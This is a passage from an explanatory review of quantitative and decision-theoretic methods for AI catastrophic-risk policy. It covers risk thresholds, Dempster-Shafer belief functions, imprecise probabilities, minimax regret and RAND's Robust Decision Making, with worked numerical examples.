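For studying catastrophe, the most serious limitation is probably the treatment of rare disasters. The experts gave ranges for *average* damage, and most people find it hard to include a one-in-a-thousand attack in an average. Murray and colleagues think their method probably understates the total risk where a few huge losses account for much of it, and recommend modelling such losses separately.

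### Thresholds and bands

SaferAI's models estimate how much damage to expect, but a regulator might only need to know whether an AI system has crossed a *risk threshold*, a level of risk that the regulator won't accept. In 2026, Krystal Jackson and colleagues proposed a Bayesian network for this purpose, using AI-assisted phishing (tricking people with fake messages) as their example. The network can combine several kinds of evidence and update its result when more arrives.

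Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system has pushed losses from phishing above the threshold. Reports of fraud then rise sharply. The regulator would expect such a rise with 60% probability if the system has crossed the threshold, and with 15% probability if it hasn't. The new probability is

0.2 × 0.6 / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.15) = 50%

A regulator who had decided in advance to act at 40% would now act. SaferAI built its networks mainly to work in the other direction, from test scores to damage, and Murray and colleagues acknowledge that theirs can't support every inference from one event back to another. A threshold network is easier to update, but it's less useful for choosing between safeguards unless it also includes the steps of the attack.

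Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, use bands of likelihood instead of exact probabilities. As Murray and colleagues describe the method, analysts start from what an AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, and trace how each could lead to harm. They then rate each scenario's severity, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and its likelihood, using wide bands because so little is known. Together, the two ratings place the scenario at one of ten risk levels. The method covers many more dangers than SaferAI's nine scenarios, perhaps too many for anyone to analyse.

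Bands make it easier for experts to agree, because one who says 2% and another who says 8% can both choose "1% to 10%". But if a safeguard cuts the risk from 8% to 4%, the band stays the same and the safeguard seems to achieve nothing. Multiplying bands also widens the range. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest estimating likelihood by multiplying the probabilities that a dangerous capability exists, that somebody misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. If an analyst knows only that each is between 1% and 10%, the product could be anywhere from 0.0001% to 0.1%, a thousandfold range. Bands are therefore better for sorting a long list of dangers than for deciding how much to spend on one of them.

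### What nuclear safety shows

SaferAI knows its first numbers are rough, and compares them with the start of quantitative risk analysis for nuclear power. American regulators used to argue that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could break through the barriers. Regulators then had to argue that such an accident was very unlikely, which required probabilities.

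In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the *Reactor Safety Study*, led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT. It combined fault trees with event trees, which start from a failure and branch into its possible consequences. The study put the chance of a meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and its summary compared the danger to the public with that from meteorites. Critics attacked the numbers and the summary. In 1978 a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis found the method sound but concluded that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty and that the summary was misleading. In January 1979 the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable.

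Two months later, a valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Regulators had concentrated on the sudden break of a large pipe. The accident roughly matched the study's finding that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk.

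This is a better argument for building models than for trusting their totals. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of a meltdown in 400 years of reactor operation is 2%, and American reactors had run for only a few hundred years in total. The accident was therefore some evidence that the estimate was too low. The study was most useful for showing which failures mattered, which is also what SaferAI hopes to learn from its models. But the industry had not acted on the study's warning, so it didn't prevent the accident. It took years more work before the commission could use a numerical standard for the chance of core damage, which was less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year.

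Rasmussen's team also had advantages that SaferAI lacks. It could look up how often pumps and valves fail, and the plants it studied would stay much the same for decades. Attackers, unlike valves, search for a target's weakest point and can change their behaviour when somebody publishes a safety study. SaferAI had to rely on two tests, one of which was out of date within months. But meltdowns are so rare that nobody could check Rasmussen's total for decades. Ransomware attacks are frequent enough that SaferAI could find out fairly quickly how wrong its models are, though it hasn't yet compared them with incident data.

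Models of loss of control don't have that advantage, because there are no past takeovers to count and no baseline without AI to compare with. Murray and colleagues expected their method to work for loss of control as well as for biological weapons and manipulation, but SaferAI has since said it is taking a very different and more qualitative approach to loss of control.

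## Can uncertainty be stated without a single probability?

An expert who gives an AI takeover a 20% probability may have plenty of evidence on both sides or almost none. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes that experts show this difference with two measures, *Belief* and *Plausibility*. They come from *evidence theory*, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. *Introduction to belief functions* (Pichon, 2025) lists risk analysis, medicine and defence among its current uses.

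### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which a player has seen only three sides. One has a star and two are blank. The player can give three different answers about the next roll:

- Belief, the weight of the evidence for a star, is 1/6, because only one side definitely has one.
- Probability is 1/3, if the player assumes that the unseen sides are like the seen ones.
- Plausibility, the weight left after subtracting the evidence against a star, is 4/6, because only two sides are definitely blank.

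For an AI catastrophe, the expert gives three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Then:

Belief = C

Plausibility = 1 − N = C + I

The triplet [C, N, I] for the die is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Without ignorance, Belief and Plausibility are the same number, an ordinary probability.

The measures suit evidence that bears on a question indirectly. Suppose a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard of murder. Lohn assigns a Belief of 0.8 to Mustard's guilt but 0, rather than 0.2, to his innocence, because if the witness is unreliable, the accusation isn't evidence for either. An analyst can treat an AI expert's warning in the same way.

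A probability alone doesn't determine the triplet. An expert who says 20% might mean [0.2, 0, 0.8], with some reason to expect a catastrophe and none to rule one out, or [0.2, 0.8, 0], with no ignorance.

### Combining two experts

Lohn imagines two independent experts, A and B, who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. To combine them, the analyst multiplies each part of A's triplet by each part of B's. If everything else is ignorance, the products are:

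| | B: catastrophe, 0.20 | B: ignorance, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe, 0.15 | 0.03, catastrophe | 0.12, catastrophe |
| A: ignorance, 0.85 | 0.17, catastrophe | 0.68, ignorance |

Belief in a catastrophe is 0.03 + 0.12 + 0.17 = 0.32, and Plausibility is 1. The OR formula from fault trees gives the same Belief, 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, because good evidence from either expert is enough.

If the remainder is certainty that there will be no catastrophe, the experts can contradict each other:

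| | B: catastrophe, 0.20 | B: no catastrophe, 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| A: catastrophe, 0.15 | 0.03, catastrophe | 0.12, conflict |
| A: no catastrophe, 0.85 | 0.17, conflict | 0.68, no catastrophe |

The conflict adds up to 0.29. *Yager's rule* counts it as ignorance, which gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29], so Belief is 0.03 and Plausibility is 0.32. *Dempster's rule* discards the conflict and divides what remains by 1 − 0.29 = 0.71, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0], so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.042.

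The same two experts' judgments can therefore give a Belief of 0.32, 0.042 or 0.03. Most of the difference depends on what the experts meant by the other 85% and 80%, so there is good reason to ask them.

The combined figure of 0.042 is lower than either expert's because both experts count as evidence against a catastrophe. When neither assigns any weight to ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as a Bayesian who starts at 50% and treats each expert as separate evidence, and both experts' figures are below 50%. If both experts had started at 1% and their separate evidence had raised their estimates to 15% and 20%, the Bayesian answer would be 81%.

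The choice of rule matters less when experts admit a lot of ignorance. Lohn also tries trusting each expert only 30%, which changes the triplets to [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The conflict is then 0.026, and the combined Belief is 0.078 by Dempster's rule and 0.076 by Yager's.

### The 250-fold gap

Lohn also suggests that some disagreement about AI risk may come from imprecise terms. Sceptics and concerned experts in the 2023 study gave probabilities of about 0.1% and 25%, a 250-fold difference, but he shows that both groups could have the same Belief, 0.0005. The last two columns show two ways to convert his triplets into probabilities.

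| | C | N | I | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 25% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 50% |

Lohn uses C/(C + N), which assumes that whatever the experts don't know would divide in the same proportions as what they do know. The player got 1/3 for the die in the same way. The assumption is much bigger for the concerned group, whose 25% is calculated from only 0.2% of the total weight. Raising C from 0.0005 to 0.0015 would double their probability to 50%, although they would still be almost completely ignorant.

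The other formula splits the ignorance evenly. The two groups' probabilities then differ only twofold, and the sceptics' probability is 25%, which is the figure the concerned group gave. So these triplets reproduce the 250-fold gap only if probability is calculated as C/(C + N).

The two groups can still have equal Belief with an even split, but their triplets must change to [0.0005, 0.9985, 0.001] for the sceptics and [0.0005, 0.5005, 0.499] for the concerned group. In Lohn's version, the sceptics are half ignorant and the concerned group has almost no evidence against a catastrophe. With the even split, the sceptics have almost no ignorance and the concerned group is about half certain that there won't be a catastrophe. An analyst therefore can't work out from the published probabilities what divides the groups.

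Equal Belief is also a weak kind of agreement, because anyone who thinks the evidence is poor can have a Belief near zero, whatever probability they would bet on. Lohn offers the triplets only as a mathematical possibility, and he thinks the groups' reasons imply different Beliefs.

Lohn advises continuing to ask for probabilities, but also asking how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. These two questions would avoid the conversion problem, though he acknowledges that analysts have had less practice answering them than giving probabilities.

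### Intervals and sets of probabilities

An analyst can also give a *probability interval*, such as 20% to 60%, without specifying which values in it are more likely. This requires fewer assumptions than a second-order distribution. More generally, an analyst can use a *set of probabilities*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares such a set to a committee whose members each have precise opinions. The interval for an event runs from the members' lowest probability to their highest.

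The encyclopedia illustrates this with an urn that contains 30 red marbles and 60 that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probabilities of drawing blue and of drawing yellow are each between 0 and 2/3. The set also shows that these two probabilities always add up to 2/3, which the separate intervals leave out.

Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability fits both choices, because the first implies that red is more likely than blue and the second implies the opposite. These people seem to be avoiding bets with unknown odds, and a set of probabilities can represent that.

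To carry intervals through a chain like Carlsmith's, the analyst multiplies all the low ends together and all the high ends together.

| Range for each step | After two steps | After three steps | High end ÷ low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 60% | 16% to 36% | 6.4% to 21.6% | 3.4 |
| 20% to 60% | 4% to 36% | 0.8% to 21.6% | 27 |
| 10% to 90% | 1% to 81% | 0.1% to 72.9% | 729 |

With n equal steps, the ratio of the range's upper end to its lower end is (high/low)ⁿ. The last row uses the same 0.1 and 0.9 as the earlier three-step example, whose mean was 12.5%. Without weights on the values, the analyst cannot calculate a mean and can only report 0.1% to 72.9%. A regulator who wants to keep the risk below 5% could tell from the first row that the risk is too high, but not from the three-step ranges in the other two rows, which include values above and below 5%.

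A Monte Carlo simulation usually gives a narrower range than the interval because it seldom draws several extreme values together. If the draws are independent and spread evenly over each range, the chance that all three fall in the lowest tenth is 1 in 1,000. The interval includes that case, which is useful if a hidden cause could make all three values low but wastes information if the analyst has good reason to think they are independent.

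These calculations also assume that each estimate is conditional on the earlier steps. If experts give only a separate overall probability for each event, even exact numbers produce an interval. For two events with probabilities p and q:

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both) ≤ min(p, q)

If two events each have a 60% probability and the dependence between them is unknown, the probability that both occur is between 20% and 60%. For three such events, the probability that all occur is between 0% and 60%, whereas assuming independence would give 21.6%.

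### Experts who conflict or copy each other

Lohn acknowledges that combining evidence can have paradoxical results, and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh's *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence* (1986). In Zadeh's example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of a concussion. Each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 as conflict and divides 0.0001 by the 0.0001 that remains, so the tumour becomes certain.

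The same could happen if one analyst is 99% sure that the first AI catastrophe will come from terrorists, another is 99% sure that it will come from a military accident, and both give AI takeover 1%. Yager's rule would leave the Belief in takeover at 0.0001 and assign the remaining 0.9999 to ignorance.

Defenders of Dempster's rule reply that the problem is in the inputs, because each doctor completely rules out the other's diagnosis. If the analyst trusts each doctor only 99%, Belief becomes 49% for meningitis, 49% for concussion and 1.5% for the tumour. R Project's *Zadeh Example* reworks the case and gives the tumour a Plausibility of only 0.019. The reply is convincing, and ordinary Bayesian multiplication has the same difficulty with zeros. But a small, hard-to-estimate doubt about the experts can then determine the result.

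Dependence between experts is probably a bigger problem for AI risk, because many of them have read the same papers. Suppose ten experts read one report, and each assigns catastrophe a Belief of 0.15 and the remaining 0.85 to ignorance. Dempster's rule treats them as ten independent sources and produces a combined Belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80.

For experts who share evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which would leave the ten experts' combined estimate at 0.15 and reduce his first pair's from 0.32 to about 0.17. Most real panels fall between full dependence and full independence. *Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* generalises Dempster's rule to cover such cases, but the analyst must specify how the sources are related, which is usually unknown.

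Laskey (2013), in *Belief in Belief Functions*, also points out that evidence theory doesn't update on parts of the evidence that have no stated probabilities. Lohn says that Mustard's probability of guilt must be above 80%. But suppose there are six equally likely suspects, and the witness, who has an 80% chance of being reliable, always accuses Mustard when she is unreliable. Before she speaks, there is a 0.8 × 1/6 = 13% chance that she is reliable and Mustard did it, and a 20% chance that she is unreliable and names him. After she names him, the probability that she is reliable is only 40%, and his probability of guilt is 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 50%. An expert's prediction of an AI catastrophe should be discounted in the same way if the expert would make it whatever the evidence.

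### Pearl's criticism

Judea Pearl, who developed Bayesian networks, objected to using Belief to guide action. In *Reasoning with Belief Functions* (Pearl, 1990), he interprets Belief as the probability that the evidence *proves* a claim, which can differ a lot from the probability that the claim is true.

In his example, Mary has made either a ham or a turkey sandwich. Peter tosses a coin to guess which, heads for ham and tails for turkey, and Paul wins $1,000 if Peter is right. Paul's chance of winning is 50%, but his Belief that he will win is 0, because neither heads nor tails would prove a win while the sandwich is unknown. If Mary tells him that it is ham, his Belief rises to 0.5, because heads would then prove that he had won. His Belief also rises to 0.5 if she tells him that it is turkey. A regulator who acts when Belief in a catastrophe reaches 0.3 could likewise pay for a study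 and then act whatever it found.

Pearl also shows that the gap between Belief and Plausibility can disappear even when little has been learned. Suppose one of three prisoners will be executed, and each has a 1/3 chance. The first asks the jailer to name one of the others who will be spared, and the jailer names the second. The first prisoner's risk is now between 0 and 1/2, depending on how the jailer chooses when both others will be spared. Dempster's rule gives exactly 1/2 for both Belief and Plausibility, although nothing has been learned about how the jailer chooses.

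Another of his examples matters more for models like Carlsmith's, whose inputs are all conditional. Suppose a catastrophe has a 90% chance if developers race and a 70% chance if they don't. Its total probability must be between 70% and 90%. But the usual way of encoding such rules in evidence theory gives a Belief of only 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, because an analyst who doesn't know whether there is a race needs both rules to prove the catastrophe.

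Philippe Smets, a leading advocate of Belief, answered that people should convert Belief to probabilities before making decisions. His method splits ignorance evenly among the possibilities, which gives Paul a 50% chance before and after Mary speaks. It doesn't help with the prisoners, since the first prisoner's risk still rises from 1/3 to 1/2 whichever other prisoner the jailer names. Pearl adds in *Rejoinder to Comments on "Reasoning With Belief Functions"* that if analysts have to convert Belief to probabilities anyway, somebody should show that the extra detail was worth keeping.

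Pearl does see a use for Belief when questioning experts. Someone who says "I think so, but I'm only 20% sure" usually wants the listener to become *more* confident. Pearl would translate support of p into evidence that is 1/(1 − p) times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Support of 0.2 gives a ratio of 1.25, which would raise a listener's probability for the claim from 10% to about 12%.

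### Elga's two bets

Sets of probabilities have their own difficulty with decisions. The philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010) that a perfectly rational person always has precise probabilities. Suppose someone's probability of rain is the interval from 10% to 80%, and they know that they will be offered two bets in a row:

| | Rain | No rain | Expected gain at 10% | Expected gain at 80% |
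|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$12.50 | −$5 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$7.50 | +$10 |

Someone who refuses both bets gives up a guaranteed $5, even though refusing either one alone seems reasonable because each looks good at one end of the interval and bad at the other. A government could make the same mistake by rejecting one programme because AI risk might be low and another because it might be high, when adopting both would leave it better off in either case.

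Elga considered several solutions. The person could bet as if the probability were the midpoint, 45%. But if the evidence doesn't justify an exact probability, it is unclear why it should justify exact odds. The person could also resolve to accept Bet B after refusing Bet A. Elga replied that Bet B has the same consequences whether or not somebody offered Bet A first, so a person who cares only about money has no reason to treat it differently.

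*Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga, 2012) concedes that Elga's argument does not defeat one rule, which is to think ahead and choose the option with the best worst-case expected gain. A person following this rule foresees that they would accept Bet B after accepting Bet A, and refuse it after refusing Bet A. Accepting Bet A therefore leads to a certain $5, and refusing it leads to nothing. The rule's drawback is that people who follow it must sometimes pay to *avoid* relevant information.

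*Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) defends imprecise probabilities and argues that people who have them can make reasonable sequences of decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bradley and Steele also note that Elga's argument would equally rule out being unable to compare two goods, such as two very different careers. That seems too strong. Elga's example is better as a warning against judging each decision separately than as proof that everybody needs an exact probability.

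### Does a distribution already express ignorance?

Many Bayesians see no need for alternatives to standard probability. Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* argues that probability theory is sufficient for reasoning under uncertainty if people use it correctly. Consider a coin that has landed heads in 50 of 100 tosses and a coin that nobody has tossed. A Bayesian might give both a 50% chance of heads, but the probability distribution over each coin's possible biases would reflect how much is known about that coin. If every possible bias was equally likely at the start, a head on the next toss raises the chance of heads to 67% for the untested coin but only to 50.5% for the tested one.

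This works well when there is an obvious distribution to start from. But suppose an analyst knows only that AI will take between 1 and 10 years to reach some ability. If the analyst treats every time in that range as equally likely, there is an even chance that AI reaches the ability within 5.5 years. The analyst could just as well treat every speed as equally likely, from a tenth of the distance per year to the whole distance. The middle speed is then 0.55 of the distance per year, which gives an even chance within about 1.8 years. A set of probabilities can include both distributions.

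A probability interval of 0% to 100% for a catastrophe won't change after any warning sign that could appear whether or not a catastrophe is coming, because 0% stays at 0% and 100% stays at 100%. To learn from such a sign, someone has to exclude the extremes, and their conclusion then depends on the limits they choose. A warning sign that multiplies the odds by ten raises a lower limit of 1% to about 9%, but raises a lower limit of 0.1% only to about 1%.

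## Can people choose a policy without agreeing on the probabilities?

Two people can disagree about the probability of a catastrophe and still prefer the same policy. Suppose a government must choose between a strict and a permissive policy on advanced AI before anyone knows whether the danger is mild or severe. The costs of each policy include its expense and any damage it fails to prevent.

| | Mild danger | Severe danger |
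|---|---|---|
| Strict policy | 10 | 20 |
| Permissive policy | 2 | 100 |

A policy's *regret* is how much more it costs than the best policy for the same case. If the danger is mild, the permissive policy is best, so the strict one has a regret of 10 − 2 = 8. If the danger is severe, the strict policy is best, so the permissive one has a regret of 100 − 20 = 80. Under the *minimax regret* rule, the government picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is the strict one.

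The rule needs no probabilities, and it also works when people disagree about how to structure the model. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies it to climate policy with 100 different model structures. A policy has zero regret in the model for which it is optimal, so the rule compares policies by how badly they do in the other models. People don't have to weight the models, as they would to average them.

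But the government in the example would get the same advice if the severe case had a one-in-a-million chance. It is usually more helpful to find the *break-even probability*, at which the two policies have the same expected cost. If p is the probability of severe danger:

Strict: 10(1 − p) + 20p = 10 + 10p

Permissive: 2(1 − p) + 100p = 2 + 98p

These are equal when 88p = 8, so p is about 9%. The regrets give the same answer more quickly, as 8 / (8 + 80).

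People who accept these costs and want the lowest expected cost should prefer the strict policy if their estimate is above 9%, and the permissive one if it is below. A committee whose members estimate 15%, 30% and 60% can therefore adopt the strict policy without discussing probabilities further, and a committee whose members estimate 0.01%, 1% and 5% can do the same with the permissive policy.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, the sceptics started at about 0.1% and the concerned experts at about 25%. If those were their estimates for the severe case, they would be on opposite sides of the break-even point and would prefer different policies. The strict policy's expected cost is about 8 higher than the permissive one's at 0.1%, and 14 lower at 25%. Research that moved the two groups to 1% and 15% would close almost half of the gap between them without changing which policy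 either group prefers. A much smaller change, from 8% to 10%, would reverse someone's choice.

The break-even point depends on the costs, and people may disagree about those too. If severe danger under the permissive policy costs 1,000 instead of 100, the break-even probability falls to 0.8%. If it costs 10,000, the break-even probability falls to 0.08%, and even the sceptics should prefer the strict policy. If the strict policy works so badly that severe danger still costs 60 under it, the break-even probability rises from 9% to 17%. So the method helps only people who disagree about probabilities but roughly agree about how bad the outcomes are and what the policies would achieve.

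Different governments can also have different break-even points. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) calculates risk thresholds above which a country's best response to its rival is to pause superintelligence development. The thresholds depend on how far one country is ahead of the other. A country that is well ahead has less to gain from racing, so it may choose to pause if it fears a catastrophe.

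### Running a model over many futures

Most real decisions involve more than two policies and dozens of uncertain inputs, so there is no single break-even number. *Robust Decision Making*, or RDM, is a method for such cases. Researchers at RAND developed it, including the three who defined deep uncertainty in 2003. It has four steps:

1. The people involved list the policies they could adopt, the uncertainties they can't control, the relationships that connect both to the outcomes, and their measures of success.
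2. Analysts run a computer model of each policy with hundreds or thousands of combinations of inputs. Each combination represents one possible future.
3. They search the results for the conditions in which a policy fails.
4. The people involved revise the policy to deal with those conditions, or decide that the improvement isn't worth the cost. Then the analysts test the new version.

Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe robust decision making (RDM) as running the analysis backwards. Analysts start with a policy and ask what would have to be true for it to fail, whereas they usually start with a prediction and look for the best policy.

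In the third step, *scenario discovery*, a model produces scenarios. One common algorithm starts with the full range of every input and repeatedly trims a thin slice from one of the ranges, choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining futures. The result might be "rainfall drops by more than 10% and imports become expensive", which is a scenario in the ordinary sense. Analysts using this method find out which factors make the policy fail, instead of guessing in advance which ones are important, as they would have to when writing scenarios by hand. They also don't need to say how likely the scenario is.

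RAND used the method for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan, made without considering climate change, was to increase groundwater use by 75% and recycled water use by 600%. RAND tested the plan in 200 futures up to 2030. The agency counted the plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the original best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 of the 200 futures.

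Only three of the six uncertain inputs explained the failures, and only in combination:

- Precipitation fell by at least 10%.
- The amount of rain that reached the underground reservoirs fell by at least 3%.
- Climate change affected imported water more than expected.

The agency's managers then considered changes to the plan. Adding a check every five years, and acting if supply had fallen too far behind demand, reduced the number of failures to about 30. Making every proposed investment at once would have prevented nearly all the failures, but it was the hardest option to carry out. The managers chose the plan with regular checks and added more recycling and more storage of water from wet years. This plan failed in 25 futures. Lempert and his co-authors, some of whom developed RDM, report that it won support even from customers who doubted climate change.

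That makes sense, because much of the new plan costs money only if the water starts to run short. A customer who expects normal rainfall also expects to avoid most of that spending.

RAND also studied whether the US government should keep guaranteeing insurers against very large terrorist attacks. Whether the guarantee saved taxpayers money depended mostly on two of the 17 uncertain inputs in RAND's model: the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses, and how much a future Congress would pay uninsured victims. This is a break-even analysis with two inputs, so the break-even point becomes a line on a graph. Two government agencies had found that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay uninsured victims nothing. Almost any other assumption about those payments would have reversed their conclusion. Congress renewed the guarantee.

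### A third policy for the two camps

A revision like the water agency's could also help the two camps in the AI example. The government could start with light rules and tighten them if a warning sign appears. If this adaptive policy costs 3 when the danger is mild and 30 when it is severe, it has the lowest expected cost for anyone who puts the probability of severe danger between 1.4% and 41%.

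The concerned experts, who assign a probability of 25%, would now choose the adaptive policy over the strict one. The sceptics, who assign 0.1%, would still prefer the permissive policy. By their estimate, though, the adaptive policy would add less than 1 to the expected loss, compared with 8 for the strict policy, so they might well accept the adaptive policy as a compromise.

This only works if the warning comes in time. If there is a 50% chance that it comes too late, and a late warning means damage of 100, the average cost in the severe case rises to 65. Anyone who puts the probability of the severe case above 13%, including the concerned experts, should then go back to the strict policy.

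*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends using forecasts to organise scenarios instead of planning around single numbers, and tying plans to observable triggers. Its examples of triggers include an AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI systems automating more than half of AI research. The second would be hard for a government to observe from outside a company. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI*, a project proposal published online in 2026, warns that when everyone has a reason to keep information secret, a trigger may appear only when it is already time to act.

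### Does counting futures bring probabilities back?

RDM's developers usually recommend *robust satisficing*, which means choosing the policy that does acceptably well in the widest range of cases. In *Tough enough?* (2020), the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine whether this rule is reasonable.

They think the main attraction of robust satisficing is that it helps avoid policies that are best according to somebody's best guess but disastrous under other probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out. Rules that look only at the worst case also avoid such policies, but they let the most extreme view determine the choice. Robust satisficing seems to take every view into account, since it favors policies that are acceptable under more of them.

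Saying that one policy works in more futures than another requires deciding how much each future counts. If each counts equally, a policy that fails in 25 of 200 futures is better than one that fails in 120. But counting them equally gives the same ranking as assigning each future a probability of 1 in 200 and choosing the policy with the best chance of an acceptable result. The analysts therefore seem to have used probabilities, even though they said they had none.

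The same problem affects the choice of which cases to test. In the first AI example, with only the strict and permissive policies, suppose analysts test every probability of severe danger from 0% to 100%. The strict policy is cheaper over 91% of that range. If they stop at 10%, the permissive policy is cheaper over 91% of the range. Even when everyone agrees on the range, the spacing of the test values matters. Between 0.1% and 25%, the strict policy is cheaper at about 64% of the test values if they are evenly spaced, but the permissive policy is cheaper at about 82% if each value is a fixed multiple of the one before.

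Mogensen and Thorstad consider a possible defence for cases where analysts count the members of a set of probabilities instead of futures. If no single member is the correct one, the weights on the members aren't probabilities, because they don't measure the chance that each member is correct. However, RDM's developers often describe the probabilities as "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct one. And the defence doesn't work when analysts count futures, as RAND did for the water agency, because exactly one future will happen.

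This objection is serious when policies are ranked by the number of futures in which they succeed, but much less so when the aim is to find out where a policy fails. If RAND had added 100 wet futures in which the water plan worked, the failure rate would have dropped from 60% to 40%, but the plan would still have failed under the same three conditions. Managers could have used their knowledge of those conditions whatever they thought about the chance of a drought.

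### What counts as acceptable?

The rule also needs a definition of "acceptable". If a government may choose any acceptable policy, it could choose one that is worse than an available alternative in every future. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest an easy fix, which is to filter policies with the rule first and then compare those that pass.

Voting theory provides an argument for asking which policies are acceptable instead of which one is best. The argument treats each probability distribution as a voter. Suppose 60% of the voters prefer a climate policy that combines a carbon tax with subsidies, and 40% prefer the tax alone. If the combined policy is split into two versions with slightly different subsidies, each version might get 30% of the votes, and the tax alone would win. This can't happen if voters approve every policy they find acceptable, because most of the 60% would approve both versions.

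RDM studies often define "acceptable" as having low regret, which can bring the problem back. Suppose analysts test the strict and permissive AI policies in six mild futures and four severe ones, and accept any regret up to 10. The strict policy passes in all ten futures and the permissive one in six. Then somebody proposes subsidising AI companies, which would gain 1 in a mild future and lose 300 in a severe one. The best result in a mild future is now better, so the strict policy's regret there rises from 8 to 11. It now passes in only four futures, fewer than the permissive policy's six, although neither policy has changed.

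A fixed limit, such as a cost of no more than 25, avoids this. Mogensen and Thorstad think a fixed limit also suits catastrophes better, because every policy has zero regret once a catastrophe is unavoidable, even though the outcome is still catastrophic. They don't claim to have shown that robust satisficing is the right rule, since other voting methods may be even better. RDM is also too new for anyone to know from its record whether it leads to better long-term decisions.

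### A proposal for US regulators

When US agencies analyse a new regulation, they normally compare its expected costs and benefits. In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (2022), the law professor Daniel Farber argues that this works badly for unprecedented catastrophes, such as runaway AI. He criticises the White House budget office's 2003 guidance, which was still in force when he wrote. The office told agencies to present several plausible scenarios if they couldn't estimate probabilities, but not how to build the scenarios or what to do with the results.

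Farber recommends RDM as one option and a simpler rule, *α-maxmin*, as another. An official chooses a number α between 0 and 1 as a measure of pessimism, and scores each policy by a weighted average:

score = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

With α at 0.5, the strict AI policy has an average cost of 15 and the permissive one 51. The official needs to answer only three questions: what is the best outcome plausible enough to consider, what is the worst, and how pessimistic should we be? Farber likes the rule because politicians, journalists and the public can understand these questions, while an expert's choice of probability distribution may hide the same value judgements.

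The rule is transparent, but it may not reduce disagreement. In the AI example, the two policies score equally when α is about 9%, the same as the break-even probability, because α has the same role in the formula as the probability of the severe case. Officials who disagree about the danger of AI would probably disagree about α for the same reasons. They would also have to decide whether human extinction is "plausible enough to consider", which is partly a judgement about its probability.

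Farber mainly proposes that agencies explain which method they used and why, with wording adapted from the rules for environmental impact statements. Farber doesn't claim that any of the methods is clearly best.

### The few applications to AI

Very few researchers have applied these methods to AI policy. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* describes computer models that test policies over many futures as overlooked in AI governance, although free software for building them exists. In the closest work from 2025 and 2026, researchers either used RDM's principles without a computer model or replaced one uncertain input with a worst case.

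Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) took the first approach in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*. They asked which capabilities a government would need in 28 AI crisis scenarios, covering loss of control, concentration of power, biological weapons and cyberattacks. To vary the scenarios, they chose three yes-or-no features for each type of crisis, such as whether somebody intended the harm, and looked for a scenario to match each combination. They then rated whether each capability would help, whether it had a substitute, and whether a government could improvise it in time.

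The team had time to rate only 13 of 65 capabilities, and no more than two people rated each one. It ranked the 13 by several rules, such as counting only capabilities that help without backfiring, or those with no substitute. Most rules produced nearly the same order, with mobilising institutions and joint international action near the top. If a fuller study confirms this, governments could start with those two before they agree on probabilities or on how cautious to be.

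The one clear exception came when the team counted only capabilities that could stop a crisis outright. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of the scenarios, while containing the deployment of an AI system qualified in 32%. Some loss-of-control scenarios also needed 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government that had only the two top-ranked ones might still fail.

Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that when scenarios are left unweighted, the selection of scenarios acts as a set of weights. In their example from US emergency planning, 12 of 15 official scenarios involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities leaned heavily towards it.

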